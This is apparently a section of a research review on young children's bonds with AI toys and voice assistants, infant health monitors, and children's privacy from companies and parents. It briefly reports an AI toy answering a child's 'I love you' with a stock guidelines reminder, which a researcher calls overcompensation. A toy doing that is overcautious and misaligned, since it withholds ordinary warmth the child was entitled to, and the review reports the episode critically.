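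Researchers who study talking devices have mostly used looser measures, such as questionnaires for parents, interviews with children, or ratings of children's closeness to a character after a single session. *AI and the Developing Child* took the last approach in an experiment with 240 children aged three to six who watched one television episode. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read descriptions of chatbot conversations and rated the chatbot on scales between pairs of words such as "fake" and "realistic". Those ratings measure how human a chatbot seems rather than how much anyone would miss it, and a child can dislike a speaker while believing it is alive.

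Observers can also count how often a child hugs the device. A hug is the child's own action, but it may not show lasting attachment, because small children hug many things they soon forget.

### Robovie in the closet

The best-known of the older studies is *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). It introduced 90 children, 30 each aged nine, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot with a moving head and arms, far more impressive than any toy of its day. For 15 minutes, Robovie showed each child an aquarium, chatted, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. The robot protested that this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and at the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet."

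In interviews straight afterwards, 60% of the children said Robovie had feelings and 77% said it could be their friend. Just over half thought they might go to it for comfort if they were sad, and a similar share would trust it with a secret. 54% said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom.

Many children were unsure what kind of thing Robovie was. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether the robot was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. "He's like, he's half living, half not," one child explained. Few saw friendship as ruling out ownership, since only 14% said that a person could not own Robovie.

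The protest makes these answers hard to interpret, because an adult asked the children whether the robot had feelings just after it had told them its feelings were hurt. No group saw Robovie leave without protesting, so the study cannot separate the effect of the plea from that of the 15 friendly minutes before it. Some of the behaviour may also have been politeness. The robot asked the children for a hug, and 94% gave it one. When it complimented children on their orange shoes, though the shoes were a different colour, 58% did not correct it, and some said later that they had been polite or felt awkward.

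Kahn and colleagues wanted to learn how children would treat a future machine. No robot at the time could have managed the conversation alone, so a hidden operator controlled Robovie, and 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was controlling it. Inexpensive devices can now hold such a conversation on their own, though they can't move around as Robovie did.

The bond weakened with age, though 60% of the 15-year-olds still said Robovie could be a friend, compared with 85% of the nine- and 12-year-olds. The study did not include younger children of the age when most own a plush toy.

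### Alexa as parents see it

For younger children, researchers have relied heavily on parents' reports. Hoffman, Owen and Calvert (2021), in *Parent reports of children's parasocial relationships with conversational agents*, surveyed parents online about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Their main analysis covered 58 children aged three to ten, with an average age of five and a half. They used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and found three groups: attachment, in the loose sense of fondness; personification, or treating the assistant as something with feelings; and how real the child took the assistant to be. Researchers had found the same three in children's bonds with media characters.

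This is good evidence that parents recognise something like a parasocial relationship in how their children treat Alexa, but weaker evidence for Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that children "develop close emotional ties with artificial beings". Factor analysis groups answers that tend to go together, so it would produce the same three groups whether the typical child was very attached to the speaker or barely noticed it. The survey also linked talking to the assistant with feeling close to it. The researchers described the relation as running both ways, but a single survey can't show whether the talking or the closeness came first. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) reports that younger children personified the assistants more than older children did, which fits the drop among the 15-year-olds in the Robovie study.

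Parents' feelings about a device may also bias what they report. In a survey by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, parents whose children showed signs of a parasocial relationship with a voice assistant were also more positive about its effect on learning. The bond may help children learn, but the same parent answered both sets of questions, and one who likes the device may be quicker to notice both affection and progress.

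### Young children with Gabbo

AI in the Early Years, a year-long project, is the closest look so far at young children with an AI toy. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published its first report in March 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, they filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at children's centres in London. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation.

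Children hugged and kissed the toy Gabbo and told it they loved it. One suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautioned that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations, and the child who suggested hide-and-seek may indeed have been pretending, since the toy can't move. She was more worried that such toys affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship means. One nursery practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't".

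When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Presumably a safety filter written with other users in mind triggered this reply. Gibson told Dezeen, in *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, that it looked like overcompensation. She also did not think a toy should return a declaration of love, as Miko 3 did when it blushed. She suggested that the toy say something like "I'm just a toy and a bot" and then offer a hug, though she wanted to test this with families first.

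When a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad," it answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." According to Dezeen, the toy had misheard the boy as saying "you're sad", which makes its reply reasonable. Reports of the study have treated the exchange as a failure of empathy, but it is evidence about speech recognition and doesn't show how Gabbo would respond to a sad child it had understood. Whatever the cause, the boy's sadness went unacknowledged. Goodacre worries that a child may tell a toy about his feelings instead of telling an adult, and so get comfort from neither. More accurate speech recognition would solve part of that problem, but it wouldn't settle whether a toy should answer a sad child at all.

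The toy was also a poor partner in pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. When another child said it was time for Gabbo to go to sleep, the toy replied that it did not sleep, according to Spichak in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*. Both statements are true, but an ordinary bear would not have contradicted the children, and pretending depends on a partner who will accept that an empty hand is holding a present.

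Play with several people went badly too, because Gabbo sometimes took a parent's voice for the child's and ignored interruptions. The toy may then answer a mother who joins in as if she were the child. If it keeps a transcript, it may also record her words as the child's. These errors occurred in favourable conditions, with the families in the study sitting beside the toy.

Curio said its products are built around parental control and transparency, according to the news agency UNB. Those are real merits in a toy that records children, because they let a parent restrict Gabbo or read what it said. But by then the toy has already responded to the child, for example by turning down a present.

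The London sessions show more vividly than a questionnaire could what can go wrong when a young child talks to Gabbo, but they do not establish how often it happens. No child played with a silent version of the plush robot for comparison, and children would probably have hugged that sometimes too.

The Cambridge team deliberately kept the study small so that it could observe play closely, and it had little earlier work to build on. The team searched four databases for research on generative AI toys for children of five and under for its survey, *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*. It kept seven of the 346 results, which covered teaching children about AI, designing toys and the experience of using them. The review found "little to no evidence" on the toys' effects on education, development, mental health or privacy. Spichak reports that all seven studies appeared between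 2019 and 2022, so they predate the spread of toys built on large language models. Only one of the toys in the studies, a penguin-shaped reading companion called Luka, is on sale.

### Older children with the same toys

School-age children treated Curio's toys less tenderly. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave the toys Gabbo, Grem and Grok to eight children aged six to 11 over two sessions. The children began by asking the toys their names, birthdays and favourite colours, much as they might ask a new classmate. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one of them, Ivy, hugged it. She later wished Gabbo had a phone number so that it could talk to them at any time.

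Then the toys began losing track of stories, kept talking when asked to stop, and sent the children to a phone app. One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Children called the toys ugly, dumb and fake, and Ivy joked about throwing one into the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues suspect that this encouraged the teasing, since a playmate would have objected or walked off.

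A hug and a threat of drowning within two sessions look more like investigation than attachment in Bowlby's sense. The children also found it uncomfortable that a plush toy was clever, and one said "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". However, these were eight children in a group with adults present, and most were used to testing technology for researchers. A lonely child in her own bedroom, with nobody to joke with about the toy, might be slower to give up on it.

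### Learning from a machine that asks questions

The best evidence in favour of talking devices comes from reading. In dialogic reading, an adult stops during a story to ask the child questions and builds on the answers. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (2022), Xu, Aubele, Vigil and their colleagues tested whether a machine could do the same. They randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a conversational agent, with or without questions.

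The agent's questions helped children in the same ways as a person's. Children who were asked them understood the story better, said more about it and made fewer irrelevant remarks. Children were randomly assigned to a reader, so differences between families are unlikely to explain the results. Cheng, Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, reported in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*. The chatbot again gave support comparable to a human partner's, and it improved both comprehension and word learning. As the title indicates, however, the comprehension gain was for children with stronger language skills, who are not the ones most in need of help.

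These agents only asked about a particular story, and they were compared with an adult reading under a researcher's instructions, not with a parent reading to their child at home. The results suggest that a device can teach without claiming to be a child's friend. They don't necessarily apply to a toy that will talk about anything, and they don't show whether the child liked the agent.

The Digital Wellness Lab's *Pulse Report* (2024) cites earlier studies in which children did better on learning tasks with a character they were fond of, so a maker could fairly argue that an affectionate toy is a better teacher. But in *Socializing Artificial Intelligence*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, researchers report from their own work that talking about maths with a character improved children's maths, while small talk with it did not. Another group had linked rapport to learning,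 perhaps because its virtual children were strangers who still had to build rapport, whereas the maths character was already familiar. If so, expressions of affection from a toy the child has had for a year would add little to her learning.

People who work with young children make a similar distinction. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, which reports the Cambridge team's survey, focus groups and workshop, found that they thought the toys might have a role in language and communication but that friendship was an inappropriate role for them. They also worried that only families with money would benefit. Most of the parents and educators in the project expected the toys to help somewhat with communication, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." But most of them had barely used such toys, and Gabbo's trouble with interruptions suggests that current toys may disappoint them.

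### Teddy bears and imaginary friends

Children have always loved things that could not love them back, generally without harm. *Parasocial relationships in children and teens* (Bond, Dill-Shackleford and colleagues, 2024) counts a preschooler clutching an Elmo doll among the ordinary signs of a parasocial bond. Georgetown University's *Recently Completed Surveys* describes young children who formed close ties with favourite characters and later broke up with them. If a bond with a television puppet is normal, affection for Gabbo is a concern only if something sets it apart from such bonds.

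A child's concern for a machine does not prove that she has mistaken it for a living thing. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which 86% of children granted moral standing to a live dog and 76% to AIBO, a robot dog. Some of the questions asked whether it would be all right to throw the dog away or destroy it. But a child would surely object to destroying her toy bear, and Kahn and colleagues point out that a person might object to destroying an expensive computer.

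Another feature may be that an AI toy produces its own replies, whereas a child playing with a teddy bear supplies both sides of the conversation. Winnicott thought that part of the value of a child's first treasured blanket or soft toy lay in her sense of having created it, and that adults were wise not to challenge her on this. The AI toy Gabbo's reply that it wouldn't sleep did challenge that sense. Jason Yip, who worked on the study of the eight older children, told the University of Washington that children used to lend toys their imagination and that "now the script has been flipped".

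Imaginary friends can be unpredictable too, which complicates the contrast. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor found that many of them misbehave, and that children complain of companions who won't come when called or won't go away. But the child invents this bad behaviour herself and can work out a quarrel through it, which she can't do with a toy that has misheard her. A toy that played along better would remove the complaint about the imaginary present, but it might leave her less to invent because it would supply more of the story.

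Memory also changes the relationship. A stuffed bear remembers only what its owner pretends it does, and it can't repeat a secret. Dangol and colleagues gave children an unfinished comic in which an AI toy mentions a child's secret in front of her family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and then putting it in the bin. Ivy wanted an apology, and planned to leave the toy alone in the playroom and tell it no more secrets. The researchers wrote the scene to be troubling, so it doesn't show how often toys reveal secrets, but it does show that these two children expected the toy to be as loyal as a friend. A child who learned that her mother had read her secret on a parent dashboard might also blame the toy, or she might blame her mother.

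The toy also depends on the company that sold it, which can change its personality overnight with a software update or charge for time with it. Common Sense Media found toys that presented themselves as always available but limited free use to 30 hours a month, about an hour a day. In another of the comics, a toy forgets a girl's friends and offers to extend its memory for $4.99 a month. Sofia, who completed the comic, thought the toy had a point and began to haggle. She treated the toy, rather than the company, as the one setting the price, which is an easy mistake when a child sees the toy as a friend.

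A child can also lose a talking device because its maker closes. In December 2024 Embodied, which made an $800 children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was shutting down and that the robots would stop working without its servers. Parents had to explain this to children who regarded Moxie as a friend. Losing a teddy bear hurts too, but nobody designed the bear to deepen the child's attachment, and its manufacturer cannot take it back.

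### Lasting effects

Common Sense Media warns that children who get used to an endlessly agreeable toy may find real friends disappointing, and that isolated or anxious children are most at risk of depending on such a toy. Both ideas are reasonable, but no study has followed children with AI toys for long enough to test them. Robovie's visitors spent 15 minutes with the robot, the eight children with Curio's toys had two afternoons with them, and Hoffman and colleagues surveyed parents only once.

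Small samples have a further limit, which matters most for harm. If one child in 20 became seriously dependent on a toy, the chance that a group of 14 would include no such child is

$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49.$$

If one in 20 children became dependent on a talking toy, a study the size of Cambridge's would include no dependent child about half the time, even if it lasted long enough for dependence to develop. For a popular toy, that rate would mean many dependent children. If the study did include one such child, researchers could not tell from a single case whether the toy had caused her difficulties or she had turned to it because of them.

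Policy papers have not filled the gap. The Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 documents on children and AI from leading organisations. Brookings' *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* reports that only 5.26% of the research explored AI's effects on relationships and attachment, which would be two out of 38 if the figure is a share of the documents.

Vulnerable users may be especially drawn to a machine that talks, and a patient one might also help them. *I am here for you* concludes that a chatbot with a friendly, personal manner appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. These adolescents were older than the owners of most AI toys, and liking a style of conversation in a written description doesn't show that it harms them. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who works with deaf children, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading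 find it easier to read to a social robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people.

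## Monitoring: clinical tests, surveys and interviews

Worried parents buy monitors, often before the baby is born, whereas talking toys are something children ask for themselves. Researchers have compared some monitors' readings with those of hospital equipment. They have studied nearly everything else about monitoring, including its downsides for the child, through surveys and interviews, mostly with parents.

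### Oxygen monitors against hospital equipment

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and also measures the pulse. Owlet built one into a sock for babies to sleep in. The sock sends its readings to the parents' phones and alerts the parents if a reading leaves a preset range.

In 2018 the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia published a test of two consumer infant monitors, the Owlet Smart Sock 2 and the Baby Vida. They enrolled 30 infants aged up to six months from the general and cardiology wards, according to Physician's Weekly. Each infant wore a hospital monitor on one foot and the two consumer monitors on the other, one after the other, for an hour each.

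The Owlet sock detected 88.8% of truly low oxygen readings (its sensitivity) and showed 85.7% of normal readings as normal (its specificity). It detected no slow heart rates, although there may have been few to detect in an hour on a ward. The Baby Vida did worse, because it failed to detect low oxygen, kept displaying numbers that looked normal, and gave false warnings of a low heart rate, as HealthDay's *Are High Tech Baby Monitors Worth It or Even Safe* (2018) reported.

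Counting individual readings may overstate the sock's accuracy, because one long episode of low oxygen produces many readings, and parents need the sock to detect every episode. *The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device*, a later test of a different product, gives Bonafide's results by infant. Twelve of the 30 infants had episodes of low oxygen, and in five of those 12 the Owlet sock showed at least one episode as normal. That is 42%, though with so few infants the true rate could be from about 15% to 72%.

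Carroll reported that Owlet's chief executive, Kurt Workman, replied that the sock was for healthy babies asleep at home, and that it had performed well when independent laboratories compared it with measurements from arterial blood. A baby on a cardiology ward is not the typical customer, but parents buy the alarm in case their baby becomes unwell at night, and a test on healthy babies would have produced hardly any low readings to detect.

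Owlet did better in later tests. In 26 premature or very small infants, the sock's readings correlated strongly with a hospital monitor's. A newer version, tested on 66 infants, gave few false positives for longer episodes. But its oxygen readings matched the hospital's only moderately, with an $R^2$ of 0.48, meaning that one set of readings accounted for just under half of the variation in the other.

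### Owlet and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had been telling Owlet since 2016 that the sock was one. In October 2021 it sent a formal warning, FDA's *Owlet Baby Care, Inc* (2021), explaining that a product measuring oxygen and pulse is a medical device when its maker intends it to identify low values and sound an alarm. The letter quotes Owlet's advertising, including a promise to "immediately notify you that your baby needs your attention". In the letter, the FDA objected that Owlet was selling the sock without authorisation, but made no finding about its accuracy.

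Owlet had pulled the sock from its website by the end of November (Kindelan, 2021, *Owlet stops selling baby monitoring smart socks*). Two years later the FDA authorised a successor, the Dream Sock, which parents can buy without a prescription (Medical Device Network). The FDA also authorised Owlet's BabySat and, in May 2024, the Stork monitor from the hospital supplier Masimo (Fierce Biotech, *Following Apple Watch's hypertension clearance, FDA warns public*).

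FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* (2025), issued in September, warned parents about the many monitors that still lacked authorisation. An inaccurate monitor can lead to unnecessary treatment for a healthy baby or delay treatment for a sick one. The warning also covers devices that never touch the baby, such as wall-mounted cameras, if they are marketed for measuring vital signs. Owlet, which had received its own FDA warning four years earlier, used the new one to advertise its Dream Sock as the only authorised over-the-counter monitor on the market.

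### Monitors and sudden infant death

Many parents who buy a monitor fear sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep. The FDA has not authorised any device to prevent it. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2022) advises parents not to use home monitors as a way of reducing the risk. Its guidance, as given in Guideline Central's *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths*, states that such monitors have "not been documented to decrease the incidence of SIDS".

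That wording leaves open that monitors may prevent a few deaths. SIDS is so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of families to test this. The academy has good evidence for simpler measures. Sleep-related infant deaths in the United States fell substantially in the 1990s after a campaign told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, and have since stayed at about 3,500 a year.

The academy also worries that a monitor may give parents a false sense of security and make them careless about soft bedding or sleeping position. This is plausible but just as hard to document. Some parents might instead become more careful, since a family that buys a monitor is already thinking about the risk.

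A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't prevent SIDS. *Rare lung disease of infancy* describes a baby with fast breathing and poor weight gain, whose doctors had considered bronchiolitis, pneumonia and other common conditions. Readings from a home oxygen monitor helped them correctly diagnose a rare lung disorder, and the baby improved over the following months. This case proves that a monitor can help, but to know whether monitors help on balance, doctors would also have to count the healthy babies who had blood tests or a night in hospital because of a false alarm, and who rarely appear in case reports.

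Reassurance is also a benefit if it helps parents sleep better. Accuracy tests cannot measure this, because an inaccurate monitor that always shows normal numbers could reassure parents more than an accurate one. Researchers would need to randomly assign monitors to some families, then compare the parents' sleep and anxiety and the babies' doctor visits with those of families without monitors.

### Cameras that score sleep

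Camera makers now offer similar functions without putting electronics on the baby's body. In September 2026 Nanit announced that its breathing monitor had qualified as a medical device in the United Kingdom. Software analyses video of a patterned garment or band, sold as Breathing Wear, and sends an alert if it detects no breathing motion for more than 20 seconds, according to Nanit's *When you find yourself checking on baby just one more time*. An outside body assessed the system, so parents don't have to rely only on the manufacturer's word. They would still want to know how often it misses a pause in breathing, or raises an alarm because the baby has rolled over.

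A journalist describes living with one of these cameras in The New York Times' *Welcome to the Age of Smart Baby Monitors* (2026). It points straight down at the crib and has recorded all but a few nights of the journalist's daughter's life. Software on a server logs her movements and when her eyes open and close. The parents bought the camera to look in on her from their phones, but they now also review a daily "sleep efficiency" score from zero to 100 and a count of how often she needed them.

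Nanit's newer sleep score uses a feature that tracks how parents' visits to the room affect sleep, according to Sleep Review, so the camera also monitors the parents. A father who sees that his visits lower the score may let his daughter settle by herself, which is sometimes the right choice but not always.

Fitt Insider's *Infant Health Data Unlocks Developmental Insights* (2025) reports Nanit's claims that it trains its models on five billion hours of sleep from one million babies and that its recommendations lead to 10% longer sleep. The first claim implies an average of 5,000 hours per baby, or nearly 14 months of 12-hour nights. Testing the second would require a comparison group, because babies' sleep changes as they grow and parents who follow recommendations may differ from those who ignore them.

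Every device also carries its own risk. In 2026, a child died after being caught in the loose cable of an Owlet camera, which led Owlet to issue a safety notice. The cable guards supplied with the camera had not been in use. But ABC News reported that Owlet knew of 91 complaints about the adhesive that holds such guards to the wall.

### Recorders that count words

Some devices record far more of a child's day than a smart speaker does but keep much less of it. LENA, a US nonprofit, makes a small recorder that a young child wears in a vest. It stores a whole day of sound. Software then counts the words adults say near the child and the conversational turns, in which one person speaks and the other responds. It also estimates the minutes of television or other electronic sound. Researchers use these counts to study language development, and parents and teachers receive reports on how much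 they talk with the child.

The recorder cannot play the audio back, and the software produces no transcript. According to LENA's *Privacy Policy*, nobody listens to the audio, and LENA permanently erases it after processing. The organisation running the programme decides how long to keep the counts with the child's details, and LENA may keep counts and birth dates indefinitely after removing the details that identify a child. A thief or a court that obtained those records would learn how much a family talked on a given day, but not what they said.

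Whether the audio is erased depends on who is using the recorder, because LENA makes exceptions for research studies in which parents have signed a separate consent form. In one such project, described in Northwestern University's *LENA Audio Recording Device* (2021), the recorder runs for up to 16 hours, and families fill in a logbook where they can choose to have the recording deleted after processing. A family that overlooks this option may leave up to 16 hours of audio with the researchers.

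The counts are weaker evidence because parents know when it is a recording day and may talk more while the vest is on. But a report on how much a mother speaks to her son still gives her something to change, without revealing his secrets. The makers of AI toys could offer parents a similar summary instead of a transcript, such as how long a child talked to the toy and what time she stopped.

### What children think a toy can hear

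In *Toys that Listen* (2017), McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues asked children directly whether they knew that toys recorded them. In August 2016 they invited nine parents, each with a child aged six to ten, to try Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, a plastic dinosaur that answered questions. After playing with both toys, each child went to a separate space with a researcher, who asked whether the toy could remember what the child said, whether the child would tell it a secret, and whether a parent could hear what the child had told it.

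The researchers counted six of the nine children as thinking their parents could hear only if they were nearby. The individual answers are less definite. Four children said no and a fifth said probably not. Only one child linked the question to whether the toy was recording. Two said they would tell the toy a secret, and both believed it could remember.

One of those two was a six-year-old boy. His mother told him that everything he shared with the doll would end up on the computer "so we could talk about it", and asked whether that would make it fun. He said, "That's pretty scary."

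The interviews covered only nine families, all from the Seattle area, so they cannot show how common this misunderstanding was, and they predate toys built on language models. The questions may also have made children seem more aware than they were, because asking whether a parent could hear suggests that one could. The misunderstanding may be easy to correct. In an earlier British study, most children and carers did not realise that connected toys could collect data, but they quickly grasped the basics when someone explained.

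The parents mostly had to imagine how they would use the recordings, since only one participant had used any of the toys before. One mother said she had no time to go through them and called listening in from another room "creepy". Another thought the recordings might help if her daughter was going through something difficult, though she would rather hear about it from her daughter. A third wanted an alert about anything inappropriate instead of having to check. None would share recordings on social media, and two planned to tell their children that the toy could record.

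McReynolds and colleagues point out that parents may not notice what alerts require. To warn a mother about certain topics, the toy has to record and process what her child says, which gives the company access to the conversation. The researchers suggested a visible sign that the toy is recording, automatic deletion after a fixed period such as seven days, and a way for children to play and control their own recordings. Playing the recordings back would probably teach children more than a visible sign, because a six-year-old who hears her own voice come out of the toy no longer has to imagine what recording means.

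### What parents consider acceptable

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster, 2019) compared parents' views with COPPA, the US children's privacy law. Its questions, based on Nissenbaum's theory, combined five kinds of device, such as a smart doll and a baby monitor, with 12 kinds of information, two recipients and a list of conditions. Removing unrealistic combinations, such as a toy speaker that records heart rate, left 1,056 information flows. Each of 195 American parents with a child under 13 rated 33 of them, from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable).

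Parents rated an information flow 0.73 points more acceptable on average when it came with a condition drawn from COPPA, such as parental consent, than when the same flow had no condition. Most flows moved from unacceptable to acceptable. Apthorpe and colleagues concluded that the law generally matches parents' norms.

The survey supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because nearly all the conditions sound reassuring and parents might have responded as warmly to a reassuring condition that isn't in COPPA. Their approval did have limits, since ratings stayed below zero when the information was used for advertising. Including a few invented safeguards among the conditions would have shown whether parents were endorsing what the law requires or only responding to how reassuring it sounds.

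Parents rated conditions about notice and consent 0.43 points higher than conditions about security and confidentiality. Among the notice and consent conditions, they gave much lower ratings to flows whose only condition was that a privacy policy permitted them. Parents who had heard of COPPA rated all flows 0.75 points higher than those who had not. Apthorpe and colleagues worried that the law's existence might reassure parents more than its enforcement justified, and the later case against Amazon suggests their concern was well founded.

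What parents say they want can differ from what they do. In the Seattle interviews, all nine parents said toys should have parental controls. The same parents received an email with a large orange button marked "I give permission", which allowed ToyTalk to record their child. All of them clicked it without comment. Apthorpe and colleagues argue that lawmakers should still give weight to stated norms, because confusing screens and poor disclosure shape what people click. That is reasonable for writing rules, but surveys are still a poor guide to how many parents will open a privacy setting.

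The survey also left out flows from the toy to the parent, the recipient that matters most to an older child. Every flow it covered went to a manufacturer or another company. Parents would presumably have approved of flows to themselves, but their children might not have, and the survey did not include children.

Newer surveys have the same gap. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) asks parents, among other things, how far they agree that AI systems may collect too much personal data. The answers can show general unease, but they do not distinguish a mother who objects to the company collecting her son's conversations from one who objects to reading them herself.

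### Dashboards and trust

The best evidence on how monitoring affects trust comes from studies of families with teenagers, not toys. In 2000 the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr reported that Swedish parents knew about their 14-year-olds' lives mainly because the teenagers chose to tell them, and less because of the parents' questions and rules. In 2013 Skyler Hawk and colleagues found that when Dutch teenagers felt their parents were invading their privacy, the parents later knew less about them, apparently because the teenagers became more secretive.

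If the same is true of a parent dashboard, a father who reads his daughter's transcripts could lose conversations in which she would have told him more. The Dutch study followed families over time, which makes it more convincing than a single survey, but it didn't randomly assign parents to snoop. Teenagers with something to hide may both provoke snooping and stop talking. Teenagers may also judge reading a diary differently from glancing at an app's nightly summary, which is less deliberate.

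Younger children's reactions are harder to predict. A four-year-old tells her parents most things anyway and may like the idea that her bear passes on messages. When Dangol and colleagues had children finish a comic about a toy that reveals a secret, Elias and Ivy blamed the toy. Parents who read transcripts may therefore escape blame for a while but still teach the child that confiding is risky.

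These reactions will matter more if monitors stay in bedrooms longer. Nanit plans for its monitors to track speech and motor skills and to stay in children's rooms into early adolescence, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Spyware for Babies* (2026). A camera installed to monitor a baby's breathing could still be filming when the child is 12 and getting dressed, even though the family never decided that it should. Parents who want to avoid this could agree on a date for taking the camera down while the child is still too young to care.

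Some monitoring of older children is clearly worthwhile, for example when a child has seizures at night or a parent has good reason to suspect abuse. Telling the child in advance may preserve some trust, but a child who knows that a parent will read the transcript is likely to be more careful about what she says, so the parent learns less from it.

### Nannies and visiting friends

Bystanders often do not know that a device is there or what it can do, according to earlier research reviewed in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes. Domestic workers are in a particularly weak position, because the person who installed the camera also pays their wages.

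Researchers have at least interviewed nannies about cameras. In a 2022 paper by Julia Bernd and colleagues, many American childcare workers judged a camera by how their employers used the recordings. An employer who checks that the baby has woken up is easier to work for than one who rings to criticise how the nanny is holding him. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, takes its title from the all-seeing eye in *The Lord of the Rings*. Parents have a legitimate interest in how a stranger treats a child who cannot talk yet. They can monitor her openly by telling her, before she accepts the job, where the cameras are and who watches the footage.

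A visiting child can't negotiate terms as an employee could, and will rarely think to ask about microphones. One mother in the Seattle interviews said she would not let her child use such a toy with somebody else unless she knew a lot more about it. We cannot tell from Apthorpe and colleagues' survey how many parents share her view, because every question concerned the device owner's own child. Researchers do not seem to have asked visiting children either.

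Device makers vary in how much they address bystanders' privacy. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined how the privacy policies of 20 video doorbells and smart cameras treat people other than the owner. The researchers expected to find little, because the law gives companies few reasons to mention neighbours and visitors. LENA, whose recorders go into classrooms full of other people's children, does address bystanders. According to its *Our Privacy & Security Promise*, the software treats other voices as a general category that it never links to a particular child, and the audio is deleted in the same way.

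The bystander can also be the parent. The Seattle mother who found the recordings creepy said her son would use the toy "to catch me saying something".

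## The arguments: when a device should stay silent

Researchers can find out what a toy picks up and how a child reacts to it, but not whether her parents ought to read the transcript. That depends on what parents and companies owe a child, and on what she may keep to herself. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several arguments for silence. Each applies better to some of the four acts (sensing, keeping, speaking and reporting) than to others.

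### The UN texts on privacy and play

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child dates from 1989 and binds nearly every country, though the United States has never ratified it. Article 16 protects children from "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 31 recognises their right to rest, leisure and play.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, a group of experts, monitors how countries carry out the convention. It addressed connected devices in *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights* (2021), after a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. The comment tells governments how to interpret the convention but is not a treaty. It mentions toys and the home among the products and places that need strong data protection.

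In the committee's interpretation, any interference with a child's privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate purpose and be proportionate. Digital surveillance should not be routine or indiscriminate, and it should not happen without the knowledge of the child or, if she is very young, her parents. A toy that listens continuously fits these conditions badly, because it listens indiscriminately and a six-year-old may not know it is listening. A baby monitor can meet them more easily.

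The comment is less helpful on play. Its passages on play mostly concern digital games and persuasive design, and none discusses a child building with blocks near a microphone. Using Article 31 to argue that a speaker should stay silent requires assuming that the right to play includes some play that adults do not oversee. The research on dens and hiding places makes this assumption reasonable for older children, but the text does not settle it.

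The texts also do not settle what to do when rights conflict. Bagattini (2025) points out in *Leave them kids alone* that the convention protects both a child's privacy and her best interests, but that neither it nor the general comment gives a method for choosing between them. The 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of General comment No. 25* reports real progress since 2021 but says that governments still need to hold technology companies accountable. A parent deciding whether to read a transcript can find relevant considerations in the texts but has to decide how to weigh them.

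### Privacy in a child's bedroom

One argument for silence applies Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to the bedroom:

1. Information about a person should move according to the norms of the setting in which she shared it.
2. In a child's bedroom, those norms let her words reach people within earshot and anyone she chooses to tell, but not a company or a parent reading a transcript.

The device should therefore not keep or report what she says, unless doing so serves the purposes of the setting better than silence would.

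The norms depend heavily on age. Few people think a mother wrongs a six-month-old by listening through a monitor. Bagattini suggests that for younger children privacy mainly means protecting basic personal information and preventing unwanted exposure, while for adolescents it increasingly involves friendships and how they present themselves. A nine-year-old falls between these groups, and families disagree about whether a parent may read her diary. The argument is therefore stronger against companies than against parents.

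Some writers argue that children should have privacy from their parents too. Mathiesen, in *The Internet, children, and privacy*, argues that parents should not monitor their children's online exchanges, because privacy from parents respects the abilities children already have and helps them develop autonomy and relationships. *Privacy for Children*, a law article, also calls for a right to privacy that may apply against a child's parents, though it seeks a balance with family life. Mathiesen writes about internet use, but her reasoning also applies well to a ten-year-old who confides in a toy, though poorly to a toddler who babbles at one.

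Contextual integrity gives little reason to object to a device that only senses. If a smart speaker just overwrites its buffer, nobody learns anything about the child. The theory does apply to some of what a device says, because a toy that mentions a girl's secret in front of her cousin passes that secret on.

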